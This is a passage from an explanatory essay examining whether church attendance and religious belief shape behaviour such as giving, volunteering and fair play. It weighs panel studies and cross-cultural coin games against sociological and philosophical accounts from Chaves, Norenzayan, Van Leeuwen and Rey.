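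Going to church naturally leads to volunteering, because churches need volunteers. Someone who starts attending may soon be running the Sunday school or making the tea without becoming more helpful elsewhere.

Comparing the same people over time controls for traits that stay the same, but it can't fully control for events that change both churchgoing and conduct. For example, a couple who move to a village when their first child is born might start going to church and helping at the playgroup in the same year, but they might have helped even if the village had no church.

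### What if every New Zealander went to church?

Joseph Bulbulia, a psychologist in Wellington, and his colleagues asked what would happen if every adult in New Zealand went to religious services at least four times a month, and what would happen if nobody went at all. They estimated the answers using data from 33,198 people in a national panel between 2018 and 2021, as Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists use cutting-edge analysis to determine whether church attendance really boosts charitable*.

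If everyone attended religious services regularly, charitable donations would rise by an estimated NZD 2.4 billion, about 4% of the government's annual budget. New Zealand has roughly four million adults, so this is around NZD 600 each. If nobody attended, donations would not reliably fall, though volunteering would drop slightly. Simply comparing people who attend with people who don't gave larger effects. Pre-existing differences between the two groups therefore seem to account for part of the usual gap in New Zealand.

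The two scenarios involve very different amounts of change. *Who Benefits from Religious Attendance?*, Bulbulia's slides for a later talk on the same panel, reports that 83% of people had not attended any service in the past month when the study began, and only about 9% had attended four or more times. If everyone attended regularly, about 91 in 100 people would therefore have to change their habits, while ending all services would change the habits of 17. Even if stopping affected a person's giving as much as starting, ending all services would have a much smaller effect on the national total, and a survey could easily miss it.

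Very few people in the panel made the change the first scenario requires. Of the 28,212 who reported no attendance in 2018 and answered again in 2019, only 241 (fewer than 1 in 100) were then going at least four times a month. The estimate for the whole country depends on assuming that everyone else would respond as those few did, but people who choose to start going to church are probably more open to its influence than people who would never choose to go.

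A longer analysis described in the slides, covering 46,377 people over six years, reversed the pattern. Increases in attendance produced small but reliable increases in donations, while decreases in attendance reduced cooperation more than increases raised it. This fits the data better in one respect, because stopping was much more common than starting and so gave researchers many more examples. Of the 5,624 people who said in 2018 that they had attended at least once in the past month, 23% reported no attendance a year later.

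But the slides are not a full published study, and their scenarios differ from those in the earlier study. More than half of the original participants were missing from the final survey, and statistical adjustments can only partly make up for that. It is still unclear whether stopping has a larger effect than starting. The evidence that attendance modestly raises giving is more consistent.

That evidence is also self-reported. If joining a church makes someone keener to appear generous, her reported giving may rise more than her actual giving, even in a study that follows the same people over time. Many of the gifts may also go to churches, which are registered charities in New Zealand and make up about 40% of the charitable sector.

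Bulbulia's team partly got around the exaggeration by asking people whether they had *received* help in the past week, since receiving help is less flattering to report than giving it. With regular attendance, people were more likely to receive time and money from friends and the wider community, though not from their families, which suggests that congregations help their members.

### Attendance or belief?

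Most of these studies measured the effect of going to services, which may differ from the effect of believing what people hear there. The Sunday laws and the rain changed how often people went to church without giving them any obvious reason to change their beliefs first. In the Philippines, the lessons made people describe themselves as more religious but hardly changed how often they worshipped. The lessons also had no detectable effect on trust or on meals given away.

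The British panels suggest the same. *The impact of religious attendance on trust, volunteering, and cooperation* (Aksoy and Wiertz, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that attendance had stronger effects than religious affiliation or the importance people gave to religion.

Part of that contrast may come from how researchers measure belief. A panel study that compares people with themselves can detect an effect only in those whose religiosity changes. Someone's attendance may go up and down with her health, her job and the age of her children, while her answer about the importance of religion stays the same for decades. If belief made her generous all that time, the method would not detect it. Survey scores can also hit a ceiling. In the Philippines, a quarter of respondents already had the highest possible score on one measure of religious commitment.

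Some evidence also suggests that the effect of attending services depends on belief or belonging. A sermon about giving may matter less, for example, to someone who attends only to please a spouse. In Britain, attending more often had little effect on people who claimed no religion, though probably few of them went often enough for an effect to show.

Attending services could affect conduct in several ways. People hear moral teaching, meet friends who may notice if they misbehave, and spend a morning away from other temptations. A man who has to be in church at nine on Sunday has a good reason not to get drunk on Saturday night, even if he doubts what the priest says. Moreno-Medina has said he wants to find out whether beliefs, friends or something else explains his results on crime. If friends explain them, that would support Galen's argument about organized nonbelievers, because a secular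 club that met every week might do much of the same good.

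## Why does religion govern some conduct and not other conduct?

Friends, sermons and a morning spent away from temptation could all help explain why going to church changes behavior, but they don't obviously explain why religion affects some behavior much more than other behavior. Latter-day Saint high priests hardly ever smoked, yet believers in general are only slightly more generous to strangers than other people are. Sociologists, psychologists and philosophers have several explanations, and they disagree even about which of these two findings is surprising.

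### Consistency as the exception

The sociologist Mark Chaves argues in *Rain dances in the dry season* (2010) that decades of research have shown consistency between belief and conduct, which he calls religious congruence, to be rare. He thinks researchers should be surprised when they find it. He also uses the term more broadly, to mean that a person's religious ideas fit together logically, that the person's actions follow from them, or that the ideas stay active from one situation to the next (quoted in Patheos' *Religion incongruence as the norm*, 2011). The "religious congruence fallacy" is to explain something by assuming any of these without checking.

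Suppose a sociologist finds that members of one church volunteer more than their neighbors, and credits the church's teaching on charity. She commits the fallacy if she hasn't checked whether the members know the teaching, accept it, or think of it when someone needs a volunteer. Xygalatas and Lang mention a case where the assumption that members follow their church's teaching fails. The Catholic Church opposes abortion, but a 2009 study found that Catholic women were no less likely to have one.

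Chaves's title recalls a remark by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who noticed that people appeal to a rain king when the rainy season is due, not in the dry months when they would need him most. They seem to know when rain comes. The phone records from Afghanistan are a partial counterexample, since farmers there prayed more when the rain failed.

If Chaves is right, what people profess should predict their behavior poorly unless something in the situation connects the two. That fits the weak correlations between religiosity and generosity. But his argument is more of a warning to researchers than an explanation, since it doesn't show why Latter-day Saints avoid alcohol more than coffee or why so many Muslims say they fast. Whether consistency is "rare" also depends on the standard. A man who breaks his religion's dietary rules five days a year is inconsistent if the standard is perfection,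 but his religion still determines what he eats on the other 360.

### A god who watches and punishes

Ara Norenzayan, one of the two psychologists behind the 2007 scrambled-sentence experiments, thinks religion changes conduct by making people feel watched. *Religion and Morality*, a review of the research, sets out his and his colleagues' argument. Neighbors in a small village soon find out who steals, but a thief in a city can disappear among strangers. People who believe that a god sees everything and punishes wrongdoing have a reason to behave well even there. Norenzayan and his colleagues think this belief helped some groups grow and prosper over the past 12,000 years, and that it spread along with them.

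If believers behave well because they fear a watching god, they should do so in private as well as in public. The effect should also depend on what kind of god they believe in, since cheats have little to fear from a god who notices nothing or forgives everything.

Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues tested this in eight societies in a 2016 study. People who rated their god as more knowing and punishing gave more money to strangers of the same religion, according to *Benjamin Grant Purzycki & CERC in Nature*, a University of British Columbia summary. Belief in a god who rewards people did not explain the result. Dominic Johnson, who has long argued that fear of supernatural punishment helped people cooperate, called the study "the most explicit evidence yet" for that idea.

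*Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies* (Lang, Purzycki and colleagues, 2019) extended the research to 2,228 people, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Hindus in Mauritius and Buddhists in the Russian republic of Tyva. In one game, each participant sat alone with 30 coins, two cups and a die with two colors. The money in one cup was for the participant, and the money in the other was for an unnamed person of the same religion in a distant village. Before each roll, the participant silently chose a cup. They were supposed to put a coin in that cup if the die showed one color, and in the other cup if it showed the second color.

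Nobody else could know which cup a player had in mind, so cheating was easy. But over 30 honest rolls, about 15 coins should end up in each cup. In another round, players chose between a fellow believer nearby and one far away, so they could cheat to help their neighbors.

In each society, the researchers picked a god that people there saw as concerned with how they treat each other. They asked participants four yes-or-no questions about whether this god watched and punished people, and averaged the answers into a score from 0 to 1. The odds of a coin going to the distant stranger were 26% higher for players who scored 1 than for those who scored 0 when the other cup was the player's own, and 22% higher when it was for a neighbor. If players who scored 0 gave the stranger 13 of the 30 coins, 26% higher odds would mean just under 15 coins, about what honest play produces. With the usual margin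 of error, the number could be anywhere from 13.4 to 16.

Other participants played a dictator game with ten coins. Those who scored 1 gave the distant stranger up to 1.25 more coins than those who scored 0. That is about three times the gap Ruberto found between religious and nonreligious players, though it compares people at opposite ends of the scale. Whether people believed their god gave rewards, and how they viewed the local police, made no clear difference in either game.

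Nobody could see what these players did, so fear of gossip can't easily explain the results. But the evidence is weaker than the total of 2,228 participants might suggest. The fullest analyses of the choice between oneself and a distant stranger covered 602 people for the die game and 802 for the dictator game. Most people gave their god the highest possible score, so the comparison depends on the minority who didn't. The results are also correlational. Someone who grew up in a strict household may both picture a strict god and tend to follow the rules of a game.

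Lang and colleagues tested for causation by reminding some participants of the punishing god with a temple, a picture or a religious object. In the games with distant fellow believers, these participants gave no more than those who got no reminder. The researchers point out that most participants committed to such gods already split the coins about equally, which left little room for an increase. The labels on the cups also mentioned religion, so everyone may have had a slight reminder. Both explanations are reasonable, but the causal claim still has little experimental support.

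Belief in a punishing god had no reliable effect on cheating people of other religions. In the dictator game, it was associated with giving them more, but this result was clear only after adjustment for how close and similar people felt to the other group.

The god's morals also don't seem to matter. If people play fair because they fear a god, it should be a god who minds unfairness. *Gods are watching and so what?* (Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues, 2023) used data from the same 15 societies, where participants had listed what angers their god. The researchers calculated how much of each list concerned treating other people badly, such as by stealing, rather than, say, neglecting a ritual. This share did not reliably predict how people divided the coins. Three direct questions about whether the god punishes theft, lying and murder had not consistently predicted it either.

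The share is an imperfect measure. Someone who lists theft, lying, missed prayers and forbidden food scores 50%, and someone who lists only theft scores 100%, though both may be equally sure that God punishes thieves. Still, two different measures of the god's moral concerns have now failed to predict fair play. Bendixen and colleagues also note that beliefs about supernatural punishment are common in small societies, which counts somewhat against the idea that such beliefs developed to help large societies cope with strangers.

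The everyday evidence is also hard to explain by belief in a god who sees everything, because such a belief should affect private conduct as much as public conduct, and conduct on ordinary days as much as on holy days. Supporters can reply that a belief affects people only while they have it in mind. Xygalatas and Lang describe studies by Will Gervais and Norenzayan in which reminders of God made highly religious people more self-conscious about how others saw them, as an observer in the room might. But if belief affects people only when they are thinking of God, the theory no longer predicts that believers will behave equally well everywhere.

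### The people in the next pew

Another explanation is that believers behave well because other worshippers, rather than a god, are watching them. Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, saw religion as something that binds a group together. Members of a congregation notice who is missing, bring meals to the sick and think less of someone who turns up drunk. If this explanation is right, believers would keep the rules that other members care about and can see them break, and would keep them less well after moving away or no longer attending.

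People also have a selfish reason to look devout, because others trust believers more. Xygalatas and Lang describe an experiment in 13 societies in which Gervais and colleagues told people about a man who had committed several murders. Some participants were asked whether he was more likely to be a teacher or a teacher who believed in God, while others chose between a teacher and a teacher who didn't believe in God. The second option can never be more likely than the first, since it describes only some teachers. But people picked it much more often when it described an atheist, and even nonreligious participants showed this bias.

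*Intuitive moral bias favors the religiously faithful* repeated the test and added an unusually helpful man. People tended to assume that he believed in God, and religious participants assumed this far more than others did. A shopkeeper known to pray may therefore find it easier to get credit or customers, whether or not he deserves the trust.

Anyone can claim to be devout, though, so the claim alone is weak evidence of commitment. The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in the 1990s that strict rules solve this problem by keeping out people who want the benefits of a church without contributing. Suppose membership brings help worth $1,000 a year, and giving up alcohol and Saturday nights might feel like a loss of $300 to a devout person and $1,200 to an indifferent one. The devout person gains $700 by joining, while the indifferent one would lose $200 and so has no reason to join. Members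 can then trust each other more.

In 2003 the anthropologists Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler looked for this effect in the records of 83 American communes from the 19th century. Religious communes that demanded more of their members, for instance by restricting food, drink or possessions, tended to last longer, but secular communes that demanded more did not. This only partly supports Iannaccone's idea. Members of secular communes also lived side by side and could see who broke the rules, so something about the religion seems to have mattered as well.

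The social account fits much of the evidence on everyday behavior. Latter-day Saints drank more outside Utah, and young American churchgoers drank more after shops began opening on Sundays. The social account can also explain some conduct that nobody sees, because a man who grew up among people who never smoked may not want a cigarette even when he is alone.

This explanation fits the coin games less well, because no member of the congregation could find out who had cheated. It also doesn't fit the abstinence pledge well, since the pledge at some schools had its strongest effect on teenagers who were the only ones to take it.

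In *Putting an End to Ancestor Worship*, the sociologist Rodney Stark (2004) criticizes his colleagues for believing Durkheim too readily. Using surveys from many countries, Stark had earlier found that moral attitudes depended more on how people pictured God than on how often they took part in rituals. But those surveys measured what people said they disapproved of. In the British panels, which measured volunteering and trust, attendance mattered more than the importance people gave religion.

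### Is a religious belief really a belief?

In *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen (2014) suggests that religious beliefs often fail to govern conduct because they are a different kind of attitude from ordinary beliefs. He calls this attitude "credence". A factual belief, such as the belief that fire burns, affects what a person does everywhere, while a credence does so mainly in religious settings.

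Van Leeuwen compares credence to a child's game of pretend. A child serving Play-Doh cookies at a pretend tea party knows not to bite one (Alabama Public Radio, 2014). The child still believes during the game that Play-Doh isn't food, but stops treating it as a cookie once the game ends. He thinks a believer can likewise hold a religious idea sincerely on Sunday and rely on a more ordinary picture of the world on Monday.

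One of his examples comes from the Vezo, who live on the coast of Madagascar. Researchers asked them whether a dead man could still, for example, hear or remember. They were more likely to say yes after hearing a story about his tomb than after one about his illness and death. A study that Xygalatas and Lang describe found something similar in Europe. People questioned in front of a cathedral called themselves more religious than people questioned in front of a town hall, though part of the difference may arise because religious people are more likely to be near a cathedral.

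Van Leeuwen uses evidence as a test as well as setting. According to a commentary with the same title as his paper, *Religious credence is not factual belief* (2016), he holds that only factual beliefs are vulnerable to evidence. A woman who believes her train leaves at nine will change her mind if the timetable shows a different time, but a failed prophecy may not change a believer's mind.

His theory predicts that religion will affect conduct most at religious times and places. This fits the results of the charity auctions, where worshippers responded more to an appeal on Sundays.

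In *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, the philosopher Neil Levy objects that beliefs about plain matters of fact also influence people in some situations and not in others, and he surveys evidence of this. For example, a passenger may know that flying is safer than driving and still be terrified on the plane. Levy adds that supernatural beliefs often do guide behavior outside religious settings.

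Levy thinks both kinds of belief shift according to how easily an idea comes to mind and how natural it seems. Van Leeuwen replies in *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation* that this conflicts with much of the research on religion. He thinks many believers are more like children at play, who aren't mistaken about what is real, than like a physicist who mistakenly slips back into everyday ideas about motion when she is tired or rushed.

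Levy has since raised another objection in *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes*, arguing that the content of a religious belief often explains why people don't act on it as one might expect. A father who believes that God hears every prayer but answers as he sees fit has every reason to call a doctor as well as pray if his daughter is ill. Calling one doesn't show that his belief is a kind of game.

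Van Leeuwen developed the theory in his 2023 book *Religion as Make-Believe*. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepts that some people may hold religious ideas this way, but contrasts them with "true believers", whose only picture of the world has God's creation built into it. The reviewer points out that Van Leeuwen has no systematic evidence on how common each type is. This matters because a theory that describes only one believer in ten would explain little about religious conduct in general.

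The high priests, who avoided tobacco all week, are also hard for the theory to explain. Van Leeuwen could say that the offer of a cigarette is itself a religious setting for a Latter-day Saint, because the Word of Wisdom makes it one. But if any situation counts as religious once religion affects what people do in it, no evidence could show the theory to be wrong. To test it, researchers would have to say beforehand which settings count as religious.

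### Avowal without belief

Another philosopher, Georges Rey (2009), argues in *Meta-atheism* that most adults who have learned some standard science and still profess belief in God are deceiving themselves. In his view, they sincerely say that God exists but don't really think so, and their behavior shows what they really think.

One of Rey's examples is that many Christians say a dead child has gone to a better place, yet mourn as though they had lost the child for good. He also thinks believers show oddly little curiosity about details they would want to know about any other powerful being, such as how exactly God brings things about.

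Duffy (2012), in *On "Meta-Atheism" and Georges Rey*, complains that Rey's claim hardly goes beyond Freud's idea of religion as wishful thinking. But if people don't believe what they profess, we would expect them to follow their religion when doing so is easy and ignore it when they have a lot to lose. Rey's claim would also explain why believers so often act like everyone else.

People sometimes fail to act on beliefs they hold. Millions of smokers believe that cigarettes may kill them, and nobody concludes that they secretly think smoking is safe. Philosophers call this failure weakness of will, and Christians have recognized it since Saint Paul complained that he did the evil he did not want to do. A man who breaks his religion's rule against drunkenness may believe in God as firmly as a smoker believes that cigarettes cause lung cancer.

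Guilt can help distinguish the two explanations, since someone who breaks a rule he accepts should feel worse than someone who never accepted it. When Hofmann and colleagues sent people prompts during the day, religious participants reported more guilt after doing wrong. This favors weakness of will, though a person could feel guilty about letting down his parents or his congregation without believing in God. Weakness of will also can't explain every failure, since most American Catholics who use contraception don't think it is wrong.

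Rey's argument from grief doesn't settle much either. A mother may cry for weeks when her son emigrates, even if she is sure he will be happy, because she will miss him. And if conduct reveals what people really believe, it also casts doubt on what nonbelievers say they believe. Psychologists have found that some people who say they have no soul refuse to sell it for cash, but it would be rash to conclude that they are secretly religious.

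*Rey's Meta-Atheism* (2005), a reply to an earlier version of Rey's essay, suggests that scholars of religion should examine its links to emotion and identity. People often say that they *are* Catholics or Muslims, which tells a listener what group they belong to as well as what they think. Brenner similarly explains why people overstate their churchgoing. If people profess a faith partly to state their identity, a believer can fail to act on a doctrine without having deceived herself about it.

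### Dying for it

The clearest counterexamples to Rey are people who follow their religion even when they suffer terribly for it. In Nazi Germany, the authorities imprisoned thousands of Jehovah's Witnesses. Many could have gone free by signing a declaration that renounced their faith, but few signed. About a thousand German Witnesses died in the concentration camps, and military courts had others executed for refusing to fight.

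Rey could answer that he is writing about most believers and that martyrs are rare. People also die for their country or their friends, so a willingness to die shows how committed someone is but not exactly what she believes. The Witnesses in the camps may have refused to sign partly because they would not betray each other.

Less dramatic sacrifices are more common and raise the same question. Jehovah's Witnesses believe the Bible forbids blood transfusions and refuse them, and some die as a result. These refusals are also awkward for Van Leeuwen, because they are medical decisions made in a hospital rather than a religious setting. But a Witness who willingly accepts blood can lose her place in the congregation, and with it most of her friends and perhaps her family. A refusal could therefore come from belief, from fear of losing them, or from both.

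### Comparing the explanations

The table compares the explanations with three patterns in the evidence. "Fits" means only that one would expect the pattern if the explanation were right.

| Explanation | People keep visible rules better than private ones | Religion has small effects on kindness to strangers | Effects follow attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency is rare (Chaves) | No clear prediction | Fits | Fits if services connect belief to conduct |
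| A watching god (Norenzayan, Johnson) | Doesn't fit, unless people forget about God when alone | Fits if few people have a punishing god in mind | Fits if services remind people of God |
| Congregation and reputation | Fits | Fits, with larger effects expected on help for members | Fits |
| Credence (Van Leeuwen) | No clear prediction | Fits, since most experiments take place in secular settings | Fits |
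| Self-deception (Rey) | Fits | Fits | Fits if people respond to the company |
| Sincere belief, weak will | Fits if other people help believers resist temptation | Fits | Fits if services strengthen their resolve |
| **Does the evidence discriminate?** | Slightly, against the watching god | No | Hardly at all |

The first pattern best distinguishes the explanations, but it is also the least certain because the evidence on contraception and temple garments conflicts. To test it, researchers would need to compare how well people keep a visible rule and a private one when they accept both equally and find both equally hard to keep.

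Small effects on strangers are consistent with every explanation, so they don't help us choose between them. Who receives the help is slightly better evidence. People who believed in punishing gods were fairer to unknown fellow believers in distant villages, which they would have no particular reason to be if the congregation explained their conduct. The same people treated outsiders unevenly, which suggests that belonging matters too.

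The explanations may also apply to different conduct. A Latter-day Saint might avoid cigarettes because nobody he knows smokes, and return a lost wallet because he thinks God is watching.

A better test would follow people who keep their beliefs but move somewhere with no congregation of their own. If their conduct depends on reminders or religious settings, it should change within days of their last service. If it depends on other members' opinions, it should change more slowly, as old friends lose touch. And if they behave well because they believe God is always watching, their conduct should hardly change.
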